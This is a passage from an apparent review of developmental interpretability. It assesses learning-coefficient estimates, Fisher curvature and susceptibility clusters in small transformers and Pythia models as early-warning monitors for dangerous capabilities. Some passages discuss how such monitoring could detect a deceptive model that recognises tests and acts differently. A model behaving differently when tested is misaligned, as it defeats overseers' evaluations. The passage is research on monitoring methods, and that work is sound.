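Wang and colleagues then used the refined LLC to look for coordination between layers. A single attention head can predict some simple multigrams, but more complex ones may need heads in both layers. Early in training, a two-layer model behaves much like a one-layer model. The researchers therefore expected any coordination to begin around LM3, when the two models start to differ, and to displace some of what the heads had learned about simple multigrams.

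To test this, they generated text with a trained one-layer model. A model can predict any pattern in that text without combining computations across layers. They then compared each head's LLC on this text with its LLC on ordinary text.

The two sets of curves were similar at first and separated around LM3. During that stage, the LLC on the generated text began to fall for multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. Wang and colleagues interpret the relative fall as a loss of information about simple multigrams. That loss was unsurprising in heads that had taken on other roles, such as induction, but surprising in first-layer heads that still helped to predict multigrams. They took this as evidence that these first-layer heads had begun to work with the second layer on more complex multigrams. They report that other interpretability techniques support the existence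 of this circuit.

This goes further than the earlier cases, in which researchers tracked a circuit that others had already described. It also gives some support to the 2023 proposal's third premise, because the refined LLC helped locate a change in particular heads. But it didn't provide early warning, because the researchers already had a hypothesis about what would form and when, and they designed a dataset to test it. A dataset that isolates the skills needed for deception would be much harder to make.

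### Cheaper ways to find stages

Estimating the LLC took a lot of computation compared with training these models. The researchers' first LLC curve for the language model took more than 30 times as much computing time as training it, and even their later, faster method took somewhat longer than training. Refined LLCs multiply the computation because each combination of component and dataset needs its own estimate.

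Task-specific scores take a small fraction of the computation needed to estimate the learning coefficient. The score for token pairs, for example, only requires running the model on some text. A developer can also calculate the weight norm, which measures the overall size of the parameters, directly from a checkpoint. However, the norm can stay the same while the parameters reorganise. Intrinsic dimension, which also changed during the transition in BERT, takes more work but still needs no sampling in parameter space.

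Hoogland and colleagues also plotted the path of each model's outputs during training and looked for turning points, a method similar to the one Olsson and colleagues applied to per-token losses. In the language model, they found turning points at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the LLC boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The outputs also suggested what the model was learning, since they favoured starting a new word at the first turning point and continuing a repeated sequence at the second. The method worked less well on the regression model, where the turning points came at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900, and the last was far from any LLC boundary. The plots also need careful interpretation, because even a random walk traces smooth turns in them.

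Another approach combines several measurements that take little compute. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained models with many random seeds and recorded simple statistics, such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which represents a series of measurements as movement between a few unseen states. The states serve as stages, and some were detours that delayed learning. This method requires a collection of earlier runs, which a developer may have for small models but not for the largest.

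Another option is to track the loss on each example instead of the average. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) does this with a method called POLCA. POLCA divides the change in each example's loss among several directions in parameter space, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. People can read the examples in each group, so the method gives some indication of what the model has learned as well as when. Without further work, the LLC does not indicate what the model has learned.

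Some early signs may be even easier to observe. Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small transformers on algorithmic tasks where the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops (*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*). During the plateau, the models often found a partial solution, their outputs tended to be repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. A developer could check for the repetition and the near-parallel representations by running the model and comparing its activations. But a sign that lasts through the whole plateau can't be used to predict when the plateau will end.

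### Does the LLC add enough to justify its cost?

The case against the LLC is that simpler measurements may be enough. Hoogland and colleagues validated their stages by matching them to changes in simpler scores, so every stage that anyone has explained was also visible in a score that takes less compute. The stages without a matching score, LM5 and LR5, have no known meaning. If the loss, the weight norm and a set of standard tests would have led developers to the same checkpoints, the LLC adds little information, while requiring more compute and settings that can be chosen badly.

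Its proponents answer that a developer has to know which score to calculate, whereas the approach in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* doesn't require that knowledge. LR3 and LR4 support this answer, since few people would have thought to watch the normalisation weights. But the answer works only against scores designed for a particular task, because the weight norm, turning points in the outputs, hidden Markov models and clusters of per-example losses don't require a known mechanism either.

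Proponents also argue that curvature misses important kinds of degeneracy. Hoogland and colleagues tested this on the regression model using statistics of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These statistics didn't show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. But curvature can be informative in other cases. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a model as it learns to count characters internally so that it can predict line breaks. During that transition, the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction, which the Hessian can detect. The LLC has no exact definition at such a point, because the point isn't a minimum.

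Wang and colleagues compared their refined LLCs with measures based on the Hessian and on removing components, and Ji and colleagues later tested the LLC against Fisher information in Pythia-1B. No published study seems to have used the LLC, the slope of the loss, the weight norm, a hidden Markov model and per-example losses to mark boundaries in the same new runs, then had researchers who hadn't seen those boundaries record when the model's abilities changed. Small transformers like those in this section would be enough for such a test, since each takes only a few hours to train.

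## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, and the distance to frontier models

The clearest LLC stages come from transformers with at most 3.4 million parameters. Ji and colleagues asked whether geometry still reflects mechanism in Pythia-1B, which is about 300 times larger and was trained on ordinary text and source code. They first worked out how the model matches brackets without using geometry. Then they measured the geometry around all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints and compared it with how much each component affected the model's predictions.

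### How Pythia-1B matches brackets

In a correctly nested string such as ( [ ] ), every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. A program can track the open brackets in a list called a stack, adding each opening bracket to the end and removing the last entry at each closing bracket. After "( [ ]" the stack holds only "(", so a closing bracket at that point must be ")". The researchers knew what the stack should contain at every position, so they could look for it inside the network.

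Their main test strings used four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, and they scored the model wherever the next token was a closing bracket. Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partly. At the end of training, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of these positions. Of its errors, 77 per cent were opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among only the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

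The skill grew gradually, so there was no sudden event to warn about in advance. The study instead tests whether geometry and mechanism change at the same time, which an alarm would depend on.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues zeroed the output of each component in turn. They also restored components one by one in a heavily damaged model until it recovered 80 per cent of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They used further tests of what each component reads and writes to assign 26 components to five stages.

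| Stage | Components | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP block and all eight heads of the first layer | Encode the current bracket |
| 2 | Five MLP blocks and three heads in the next five layers | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in later layers | Read the type of the last open bracket |
| 4 | One MLP block in the twelfth layer | Turn that type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | The last three MLP blocks | Shape the final prediction |

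The evidence for the stack is strong. The researchers identified 24 directions in the model's activations that represent it. When they removed these directions from the outputs of the stage 2 components, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. When they removed 24 random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

A probe alone would have been misleading here. On strings with two bracket types, a probe of the untrained network already accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in current nesting depth, so an alarm based on it would have gone off at step zero. The network did have to learn the distance back to the last open bracket. A probe for that distance accounted for 3 per cent of the variation at the start of training and 68 per cent at the end.

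The heads in the circuit also changed during training. Of three heads the researchers followed in the eighth layer, one mattered most at step 1,000, another at step 3,000, and the third at the end. By step 32,000, removing either of the first two slightly improved the model's preference for the correct bracket. A developer who had found the circuit early and kept watching the same heads would have misjudged how the skill was developing.

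### Total curvature and the number of constrained directions

Ji and colleagues changed the usual LLC measurement in two ways. First, they replaced the loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and those of the altered model, which measures how much the predictions have changed. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint itself, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum, as the definition of the LLC requires. Second, they limited how far the altered model could differ from the checkpoint. For example, the KL divergence could not exceed 0.02 nats, and accuracy could not change by more than 2 percentage points.

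When the divergence rises as a parabola in every direction, the LLC estimate for a component is

½ × the sum over all directions of sμ / (1 + sμ),

where μ is the curvature in one direction, from the Fisher information matrix. The setting s increases with the weight given to the data and with the distance that the sampler may travel. What the estimate measures depends on s, as three invented components show.

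| Component | Total curvature | Estimate at s = 10 | Estimate at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction with curvature 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 directions with curvature 0.0001 each | 0.01 | 0.05 | 49.5 |
| One direction with curvature 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

At small s, the estimate is roughly proportional to the total curvature, known as the Fisher trace. At large s, it is about half the number of constrained directions, however steep they are. The LLC itself is the limit of the estimate as s goes to infinity.

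In Pythia-1B, the estimate did not stabilize at any s the researchers tried. Each tenfold increase in s between 10,000 and 1,000,000 multiplied the estimate by about four, and above that range it grew even faster. The model's directions range continuously from steep to nearly flat, so no gap separates the ones to count from the rest. A developer can still compare checkpoints at the same s, but the estimate is not the LLC that the theory defines.

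### Does the geometry follow the mechanism?

A rank correlation is 1 when two measurements give the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate in the small-s range had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of zeroing each of the 144 components. Its correlation with the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature, was 0.997, so it provided almost no information beyond curvature.

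For early warning, changes over time matter more. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in the effect of zeroing that component. The median correlation was 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components.

Most of this correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the typical effect of zeroing any component, rather than the effect of zeroing that component, the correlation was 0.50. Nearly all the traces moved together, falling by a median factor of 9.4 and then rising again late in training. A developer watching one head's Fisher trace would therefore learn whether components in general were gaining or losing influence, but very little about that head.

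The researchers also traced where the changes came from by building hybrid models, with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. A component's own weights accounted for only 21 per cent of the changes in its Fisher trace, while layers after it accounted for 44 per cent and layers before it for 35 per cent. The late rise came almost entirely from changes in the component's input, and its own weights alone would have lowered the trace. This is a problem for the 2023 proposal's third premise, that researchers can locate each change in a subset of the weights, because a head's geometry can change as a result of something that formed elsewhere.

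The large-s count is much more specific. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with the component's own effect and only 0.13 with the typical effect. But the correlation with the component's own effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit, where the count was most needed, compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. The circuit's components became more important by strengthening directions that the data already constrained, as in the table's third row, where the curvature doubles and the count stays at 0.50.

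Another measure, the gain Fisher, was both specific and accurate. It measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's whole output is scaled up or down slightly. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with the component's own effect and at 0.12 with the typical effect. The high correlation with the component's own effect is not very surprising, because turning a component down a little is a mild version of turning it off. The gain Fisher is purely a measure of curvature and needs no sampler.

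The LLC can add to the Fisher information only through terms beyond curvature, and here those terms were tiny. They typically made up 0.03 per cent of the estimate at an s of 10,000 where the model's predictions stayed intact, and grew to several per cent only when the sampler moved far enough to start changing the predictions. Even then they followed another model-wide trend and didn't indicate any component's role. Other models may differ, because curvature did miss the late stages in the small regression transformer. But in the one large language model where anyone has compared the LLC with a known circuit, the Fisher information worked as well as the LLC.

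The agreement also weakened when Ji and colleagues tested brackets in ordinary text. The final-checkpoint correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16, and it was slightly negative among attention heads. They had identified the circuit only on artificial strings, and the natural sample had 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the artificial strings. The model still used some of the same mechanism on natural text, since removing the stack directions cut its accuracy there from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent.

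The result also depends on how the sampler scales its moves. In the main analysis, it moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the surrounding weights. When it moved all weights by the same absolute amount, the correlations were 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The true LLC doesn't depend on such choices, but the estimate does, and a developer monitoring a new ability wouldn't have a known circuit to show which scaling works better.

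### A sampler that leaves the model behind

Ji and colleagues set explicit limits on their samples because the standard sampler doesn't stay near the checkpoint in Pythia-1B, mainly due to its random noise. With a step size of 0.00001, noise alone moves a weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04 over 160 steps, which is about three times the size of a typical weight. The sampler also pulls weights towards the checkpoint, but at the standard strength of 100, this pull would still let an unconstrained weight move a typical distance of 1/√100 = 0.1.

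The researchers tested the settings from the usual software library for LLC estimation on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. The median displacement was about three times the typical size of a weight, or seven times with a larger step. None of the sampling chains ended at weights that kept the model's predictions intact.

The sampling could fail in two opposite ways. In the researchers' own first sweep, which used a much weaker pull, the final model's average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats. Guessing evenly among all 50,304 possible tokens gives a loss of 10.83, so the model had lost almost all its ability to predict closing brackets. With the library's settings and the smaller step, the sampler instead trained the model on the small test batch, and the loss fell to 0.81. Because the sampled losses were below the checkpoint's own, the LLC estimate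 was negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions, which is impossible for a true LLC.

This problem doesn't invalidate all earlier LLC results. Researchers matched the stages in small transformers to independent changes in behaviour, so those curves carried information about training regardless of what the sampler was doing. Those studies also used different models, batches and settings. The doubt is about how to interpret the curves. If the sampler moved far from the checkpoint, the curve describes how the model responds to heavy damage, rather than how much the parameters can vary nearby without raising the loss. Researchers could check this by reporting how far the samples moved and how much the predictions changed alongside each LLC curve.

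A far-ranging sampler may pick up something useful. In Pythia-1B, its estimates followed the model's gradual learning of the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after controls, and none of the local measurements did. But the correlation from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the estimates did not show when the feature was forming fastest, which an alarm would need to do.

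### LLC estimates beyond one billion parameters

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true LLC of a model that size, so they used compression as an independent check. They rounded every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest set that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats.

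The connection to the LLC comes from volume. If the parameters have little room to move before the loss rises, the rounding must be finer. For a model with d parameters, the theory gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where ε is the tolerated rise in loss. If λ is a tenth of d, for instance, halving the tolerance costs a tenth of a bit more per weight. As predicted, models with a higher estimated LLC were harder to compress, and over a wide range of checkpoints the relation was close to a straight line (R² = 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints.

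This is good evidence that the estimates aren't just noise at nearly seven billion parameters. The study also used a sampler that Ji and colleagues didn't test, which adapts the step size to each parameter. But the estimated LLC and the difficulty of compression both rose throughout the fitted range. Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate strongly, much as the Fisher traces did, so this checks only the overall trend, not the timing of individual changes. A developer could also track compressibility directly, by rounding the weights and running the model. Urdshals and colleagues say the two main limitations are that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

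Ji and colleagues mention one larger case, which used susceptibilities to study a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers during training) with 9 billion parameters. In a job advertisement that closed in January 2026, Timaeus sought engineers to scale its experiments to models of around 100 billion parameters, and its work on susceptibilities to models of up to 20 billion. Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so it is hard to say how close even 100 billion parameters would be to the size of frontier models.

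### What monitoring would cost

In the small transformers, the first LLC curve took more than 30 times as much computation as training. This ratio should improve with scale. If a sampling step costs as much per token as a training step, the size of the model cancels out, and

share of training compute = (sampler steps × chains × tokens per step × checkpoints) / training tokens.

The first sweep of Pythia-1B used two chains and batches of eight strings of 128 tokens, or 1,024 tokens per batch. A whole-model estimate took 210 steps, which comes to 210 × 2 × 1,024 = 430,080 tokens. Over 154 checkpoints, the total is about 66 million tokens. If Pythia-1B trained on about 300 billion tokens, this is about 0.02 per cent of that number.

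The table extends this to other measurements, assuming that a forward pass takes a third as much compute as a training step, and that measuring the curvature along one direction takes twice as much as a training step. The figures leave out the savings from reusing earlier layers' results and the extra compute needed for high-precision arithmetic.

| Measurement at all 154 checkpoints | Work at each checkpoint | Share of training compute |
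|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model, standard sampler | 210 steps, 2 chains | 0.02% |
| LLC of each of 144 components, standard sampler | 160 steps, 2 chains per component | 2.4% |
| Curvature spectrum of each component | 128 curvature measurements on 16,384 tokens | 31% |
| Gain Fisher of each component | 4 forward runs on 16,384 tokens | 0.16% |
| Effect of zeroing each component | 1 forward run on 16,384 tokens | 0.04% |

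The LLC estimates that take little compute come from the sampler that drifted away from the trained model, so the saving is not worthwhile. The curvature spectrum, which was used to count the constrained directions, takes over ten times as much compute as the component-by-component sampling. Zeroing the components takes almost no compute and measures their effect directly. A developer who has already chosen a task and collected examples of it has little reason to estimate that effect from geometry.

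Suppose a much larger model has 10,000 components and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. With the same settings and number of checkpoints, sampling every component would take 3.4 per cent of the training compute, and computing the curvature spectra would take 43 per cent. A developer could spare the compute for the sampling, and could reduce the compute for the spectra by measuring fewer components. Compute is therefore a smaller obstacle than validity, unless a reliable sampler needs many more steps in larger models.

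### Differences that size doesn't capture

Pythia has a simpler architecture than many newer models because every token passes through every component. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. An expert that handles one token in a thousand would receive about 16 tokens from a batch of 16,384, which is very little data for measuring its geometry. A tiny change in the router's weights can also send a token to a different expert and make the prediction jump, whereas the theory behind the LLC assumes that predictions vary smoothly with the parameters.

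Developers also train their models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian theory to this case. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than the most it could have earned. The extended theory predicts that training moves from simple behaviour with high regret to more complex behaviour with low regret.

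They confirmed this in a gridworld, a simulated environment in which an agent moves between squares. During training, regret fell in sharp steps while the LLC rose, a pattern they call opposing staircases. But regret measures behaviour, so a developer could see these changes in the agent's rewards.

Long tasks would make the measurement much harder because each sampling step needs a fresh estimate of how well the altered agent performs. If one attempt at a task takes an hour, a chain of 160 steps takes nearly a week, even with many attempts running in parallel at each step. By then training may have moved far beyond the checkpoint. A developer could instead record some attempts once and use the KL divergence, as Ji and colleagues did, to measure how changes in the weights alter the model's predictions on those recordings. This would be much faster, but it would only show how firmly the weights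 fix the recorded behaviour, and an agent with a new strategy may behave quite differently.

Rare behaviours are the most serious difficulty, because all these measurements average over data. Suppose a direction in the weights has a curvature of 0.01 on inputs that trigger some dangerous behaviour, and zero on all others. If every input triggered the behaviour, the direction would add 0.50 to the count at an s of 1,000,000, as in the earlier table. If one position in a million triggers it, the average curvature is 0.00000001 and the direction adds 0.005. Even that is optimistic, because a random batch of 16,384 tokens has less than a 2 per cent chance of containing such a position. The developer could restrict the measurement to inputs that trigger the behaviour, but only if they already had examples of it.

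## Susceptibility maps: seeing that something changed and finding out what it does

Susceptibilities partly avoid the problem of averaging over data, because researchers can calculate them one token at a time. Baker, Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from physics in *Structural Inference* (2025). A physicist can learn about a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the response. For a neural network, researchers instead make a small change to the data and measure how one component, such as an attention head, responds.

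### How to calculate a susceptibility

Researchers choose one head in a checkpoint, hold all the other weights fixed, and sample nearby settings of the head's weights with the sampler used for the LLC. At each setting, they record φ, the model's loss L on ordinary data minus its loss at the checkpoint. The average of φ over the samples is the head's weight-refined LLC divided by nβ.

If we then change the data slightly by making one token more common after a particular context, the sampler more often samples settings that predict this token well, so the average of φ shifts. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this shift as the data changes, divided by nβ.

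In theory, this rate equals a covariance under the original data:

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L],

where ℓ is the loss on the chosen token. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can therefore use one set of samples for any number of tokens, without ever changing the data.

For example, suppose a head has a single weight u, which training has set to 0, and the next token is either A or B, equally often. Near u = 0, the loss is 1 + 0.5u² on A and 1 − 0.1u² on B, so the overall loss is their average, 1 + 0.2u². If nβ is 5 and the pull towards the checkpoint is negligible, the average of u² over the samples is 1/(2 × 5 × 0.2) = 0.5, so the average of φ is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

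Replacing 10 per cent of the data with copies of A changes the sampler's loss to 1 + 0.23u², which holds u closer to zero, and the average of φ falls to 0.087. With copies of B instead, the loss becomes 1 + 0.17u² and the average of φ rises to 0.118. The covariance formula gives the exact rates. Since u² has a variance of 0.5 under the original data, the susceptibility is −0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.03 for A and +0.03 for B.

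Moving this head's weight away from its trained value makes A less likely and B more likely, so the trained head supports A and works against B. Baker and colleagues call a negative susceptibility, like A's, "expression" and a positive one, like B's, "suppression". In practice they first subtract each head's average, so the sign shows how a token compares with other tokens.

Their estimate differs slightly from an ordinary covariance because they multiply the average of φ, taken while only the head's weights vary, by the average of ℓ − L, taken while all the model's weights vary. The second average is the same for every head, so it could make the heads' susceptibilities rise and fall together from token to token even if the heads have different functions.

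### Recovering a known circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the two-layer language model whose LLC stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. They took 20,000 tokens from each of a range of sources, such as code, legal opinions and emails, and calculated every head's susceptibility to each token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combination of heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the one that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

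The first component accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads responded similarly, with positive values for the ends of words and negative values for the starts of words and spaces. Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has learned to divide text into words. The average shared between heads may also contribute.

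The second component separated the heads of the induction circuit, which tended to express repeated sequences, from the other heads, which suppressed them. This held in all four training runs, each with a different random seed, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the component accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second. Baker and colleagues could recognise it because earlier work had already identified the circuit's heads. Someone who had never heard of induction heads would have had to decide that such a small component was worth investigating.

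### The map during training

In *Structural Inference*, the token-by-token analysis covered only the end of training. Wang, Baker and colleagues extended it to earlier checkpoints of the same model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). The model has 16 heads, so each token in its context has a list of 16 susceptibilities. They calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens and drew a map at each of four checkpoints using UMAP, a method that places tokens with similar lists close together. They coloured the tokens by eight categories chosen in advance, including word endings, numbers, induction patterns and spacing.

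The map is long and thin because a single component dominates the variation. At step 900 the colours were mostly mixed. By step 17,500 the map had thickened, with repeated sequences along one side and word endings along the other. The second component's share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Wang and colleagues attribute the thickening to the induction circuit.

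The heads' average susceptibility to repeated sequences began to rise slowly at around step 2,000, then quickly sometime before step 10,000. The slow rise looks like an early sign, because most of the change in the heads' attention and in the model's use of context came after step 8,500. But computing this average requires deciding beforehand to collect repeated sequences. The map showed no separation at step 9,000, even with those sequences coloured, although the stage in which induction heads form had begun by then. Direct measurement also shows the circuit's heads starting to work together from about step 2,000. The susceptibilities therefore agree with what researchers already knew about the circuit, but nobody has shown that they could have given an earlier warning.

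A susceptibility map needs only one checkpoint, unlike the crosscoder features described earlier, so a developer could draw one in the middle of a run. But Wang and colleagues used the LLC stages of the completed run to choose which checkpoints to show.

### An unexpected structure for spaces

The other large change on the map is a better test of unsupervised monitoring. Spacing tokens, such as spaces, tabs and newlines, were initially spread along the map. Their average susceptibility began to fall around step 1,000. At step 9,000, one group of them had separated from everything else. By the end of training, this group had rejoined the main body as a protrusion that Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin.

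Nobody was looking for this structure, and earlier studies of the same model hadn't reported it. That supports the case for unsupervised monitoring, because a developer can't write a test for a danger no one has imagined. But the discovery wasn't entirely unsupervised, because "spacing" was already one of the eight colour categories, which made the group easy to notice and suggested what it might be about.

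The map didn't show what the structure does, so the researchers read examples from the fin and saw that most were spaces that followed other spaces, as in indented code. They then coloured about 42,000 spacing tokens by the number of spacing tokens immediately before them. The number tended to increase towards the fin's outer edge, where some tokens came after hundreds of spaces. Finally, they averaged each head's susceptibilities for increasingly long runs of spaces and found that the averages also changed with length. They concluded that the model had developed a structure, possibly spread across many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them.

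The paper doesn't report how long this took, but a person had to notice the group, read the examples, guess that the length of the run of spaces mattered, and choose a way to check. This was a fairly easy case, since the tokens in the fin look alike and spaces are easy to count. Recognising a structure used to mislead a reader would require much more interpretation.

The check showed that susceptibilities vary with the number of preceding spaces, but this doesn't establish that the model counts. A head that spreads its attention over recent tokens will respond more strongly as more of them are spaces, even if no part of the model uses the number. Induction heads may also respond, because a run of spaces is a repeated sequence. (The researchers' definition of an induction pattern excludes spaces, so their categories wouldn't reveal this.)

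Wang and colleagues ran no causal test, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain the mechanism. One possible test would use code indented by multiples of four spaces. If the model is counting spaces, it should assign a lower probability to another space after eight spaces than after seven. Researchers could then change the outputs of the heads that respond most strongly and see whether this difference disappears.

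The fin is unlikely to be an artifact of the plotting method. It appeared in all four training runs, and Wang and colleagues discarded any pattern that didn't persist across a wide range of UMAP settings. But it separated early from the main body in only two of the runs, so an alarm designed to detect a group breaking away could have missed the fin in the other two. The fin also didn't show up in a plot of the first three principal components, so whether anyone would see it depended on the choice of method.

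### Clusters in the Pythia models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced visual inspection with an algorithm that finds clusters. They sampled 780,000 tokens in context and calculated susceptibilities for Pythia-14M, the smallest model they studied. They linked each token to the 45 with the most similar susceptibilities, giving closer pairs stronger links. The algorithm then looked for groups with low conductance, which for a small group is

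strength of links leaving the group / total strength of its members' links.

For example, if the links of a group's members have a total strength of 1,000, and links leading outside the group account for 50 of that, the group has a conductance of 0.05. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

The algorithm found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. Some clusters separate uses of the same symbol, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one that marks italics. Other clusters group different tokens with a similar role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues also ran the algorithm on five larger models.

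| Model | Parameters | Components measured | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

The method found fewer patterns in the larger models, even though a larger model presumably learns more, and most of those it found had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder with more parameters and that distances get noisier with more components. They also found that Pythia-14M's clusters still had low conductance when they used susceptibilities from the larger models, so those patterns persist in the larger models. The decline is still a bad sign for monitoring, because the larger models are the ones that might have learned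 something dangerous.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels for the 510 clusters, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also checked 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters, some of them chosen to illustrate particular kinds of pattern. In seven of the 12, more than 90 per cent of the examples fitted the cluster's theme, and only one cluster fell below 75 per cent. Exceptions in the cluster labelled "months and seasons" included years and the word "date", so its label may be too narrow. The check tests how well the labels describe the examples, but not whether the model being studied uses the mechanisms they suggest.

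### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

For an independent comparison, Gordon and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. None was available for Pythia-14M, so they used features from three layers of Pythia-70M. They counted a feature as matching a cluster if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens, compared with nearby text, in at least 80 per cent of the examples tested. They found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters (51 per cent). Almost all the matching features were active on less than 5 per cent of examples from other clusters.

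This is reasonable evidence that the clusters aren't an artefact of the susceptibility method. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because a feature that responds to one common word can match every cluster made up of that word. One feature matched three clusters of the word "and" in lists. Another matched a journal's code in citations, the ")?" at the end of maths questions, and a pair of zeros in reference numbers. So at least some of the matches don't mean that both methods found the same pattern.

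### Do susceptibilities add anything to per-token losses?

The example with tokens A and B shows that they can in principle. Both tokens have a loss of 1 at the checkpoint, but their susceptibilities have opposite signs.

The evidence from real models is limited. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between one head's susceptibilities and the per-token losses at the end of training. They also found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and the effect of removing a head, which they tested for two heads on two datasets. This shows that the measurements differ, but random noise would also be uncorrelated with the loss. Susceptibilities separated the induction circuit in all four runs, which is better evidence that they carry useful information.

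Gordon and colleagues tested another simple alternative by varying the weights with random noise, so that the loss no longer influenced which settings they sampled. They still found 288 clusters, more than half as many as they found using the loss, but these no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss landscape therefore adds some detail.

None of these experiments tracked per-token losses and susceptibilities through the same training run to see which revealed a change first. Researchers could start with the spacing structure, plotting the loss on each space against the number of consecutive spaces before it at every checkpoint. If the model learned to use this number for prediction, the plot might show it by step 9,000, with far less computation than susceptibilities require. Methods that group tokens by how their losses change, such as POLCA, might find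 the structure even if nobody thought to examine spaces.

The difference in cost is large. Baker and colleagues report spending about $5,000 to calculate susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at one checkpoint. At that price, covering 29 checkpoints, the number they used to follow their small model, would cost about $145,000. In the cluster study, a run on one model took up to five days on 16 to 40 GPUs. A warning could therefore arrive days after the checkpoint it described, unless the developer paused training or used more hardware.

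### From a labelled change to a dangerous one

A detector can show that a model has changed, and susceptibilities can also show which heads and which text are involved. Neither is enough to show what the change does. A researcher has to propose a function, and the name they give a cluster is a hypothesis they still need to test by intervening on the model.

The clusters in Pythia-14M show how easily a label could mislead. Several involve test questions, including clusters for the bracket before a multiple-choice option, the double space between options, and "True" or "False" as an answer. If similar clusters appeared in a frontier model, a label such as "recognises test questions" would sound alarming, because a deceptive model needs to recognise tests. In a 14-million-parameter model trained to predict text, they are almost certainly just formatting patterns. We can't tell from the label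 alone whether a model has only learned formatting or behaves differently because it recognises a test.

None of the three studies reports a susceptibility result for deception or any other safety-relevant disposition. Gordon and colleagues describe even their most abstract clusters as quite low-level. Susceptibilities could still help in principle, because two models that give the same answers may respond differently when their weights vary. To detect deception this way, researchers would need to compare models known to be deceptive with honest ones and find a difference that held up in new models.

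Researchers would also need the right text. The cluster algorithm ignores groups of fewer than 20 tokens, so in a sample of 780,000, a pattern must occur at least about once in every 39,000 tokens to form a cluster. The algorithm also leaves out the dense middle of the data, where a structure that many heads share with ordinary prediction might lie. A disposition may barely affect how the model predicts ordinary text, so researchers would again need to know which situations bring it out.

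If a suspicious cluster appeared, a developer could change the outputs of the heads involved and test whether the suspected behaviour changed too. Gordon and colleagues also propose running the method in reverse, choosing training data to produce a desired change in the model's structure. If the new data weakened both the supposed mechanism and the behaviour, that would support the developer's label for the cluster. Both tests require the developer to specify a behaviour that would count against the label. Nobody has yet done this, even for the spacing fin.

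## Blind forecasts of induction heads, and false alarms

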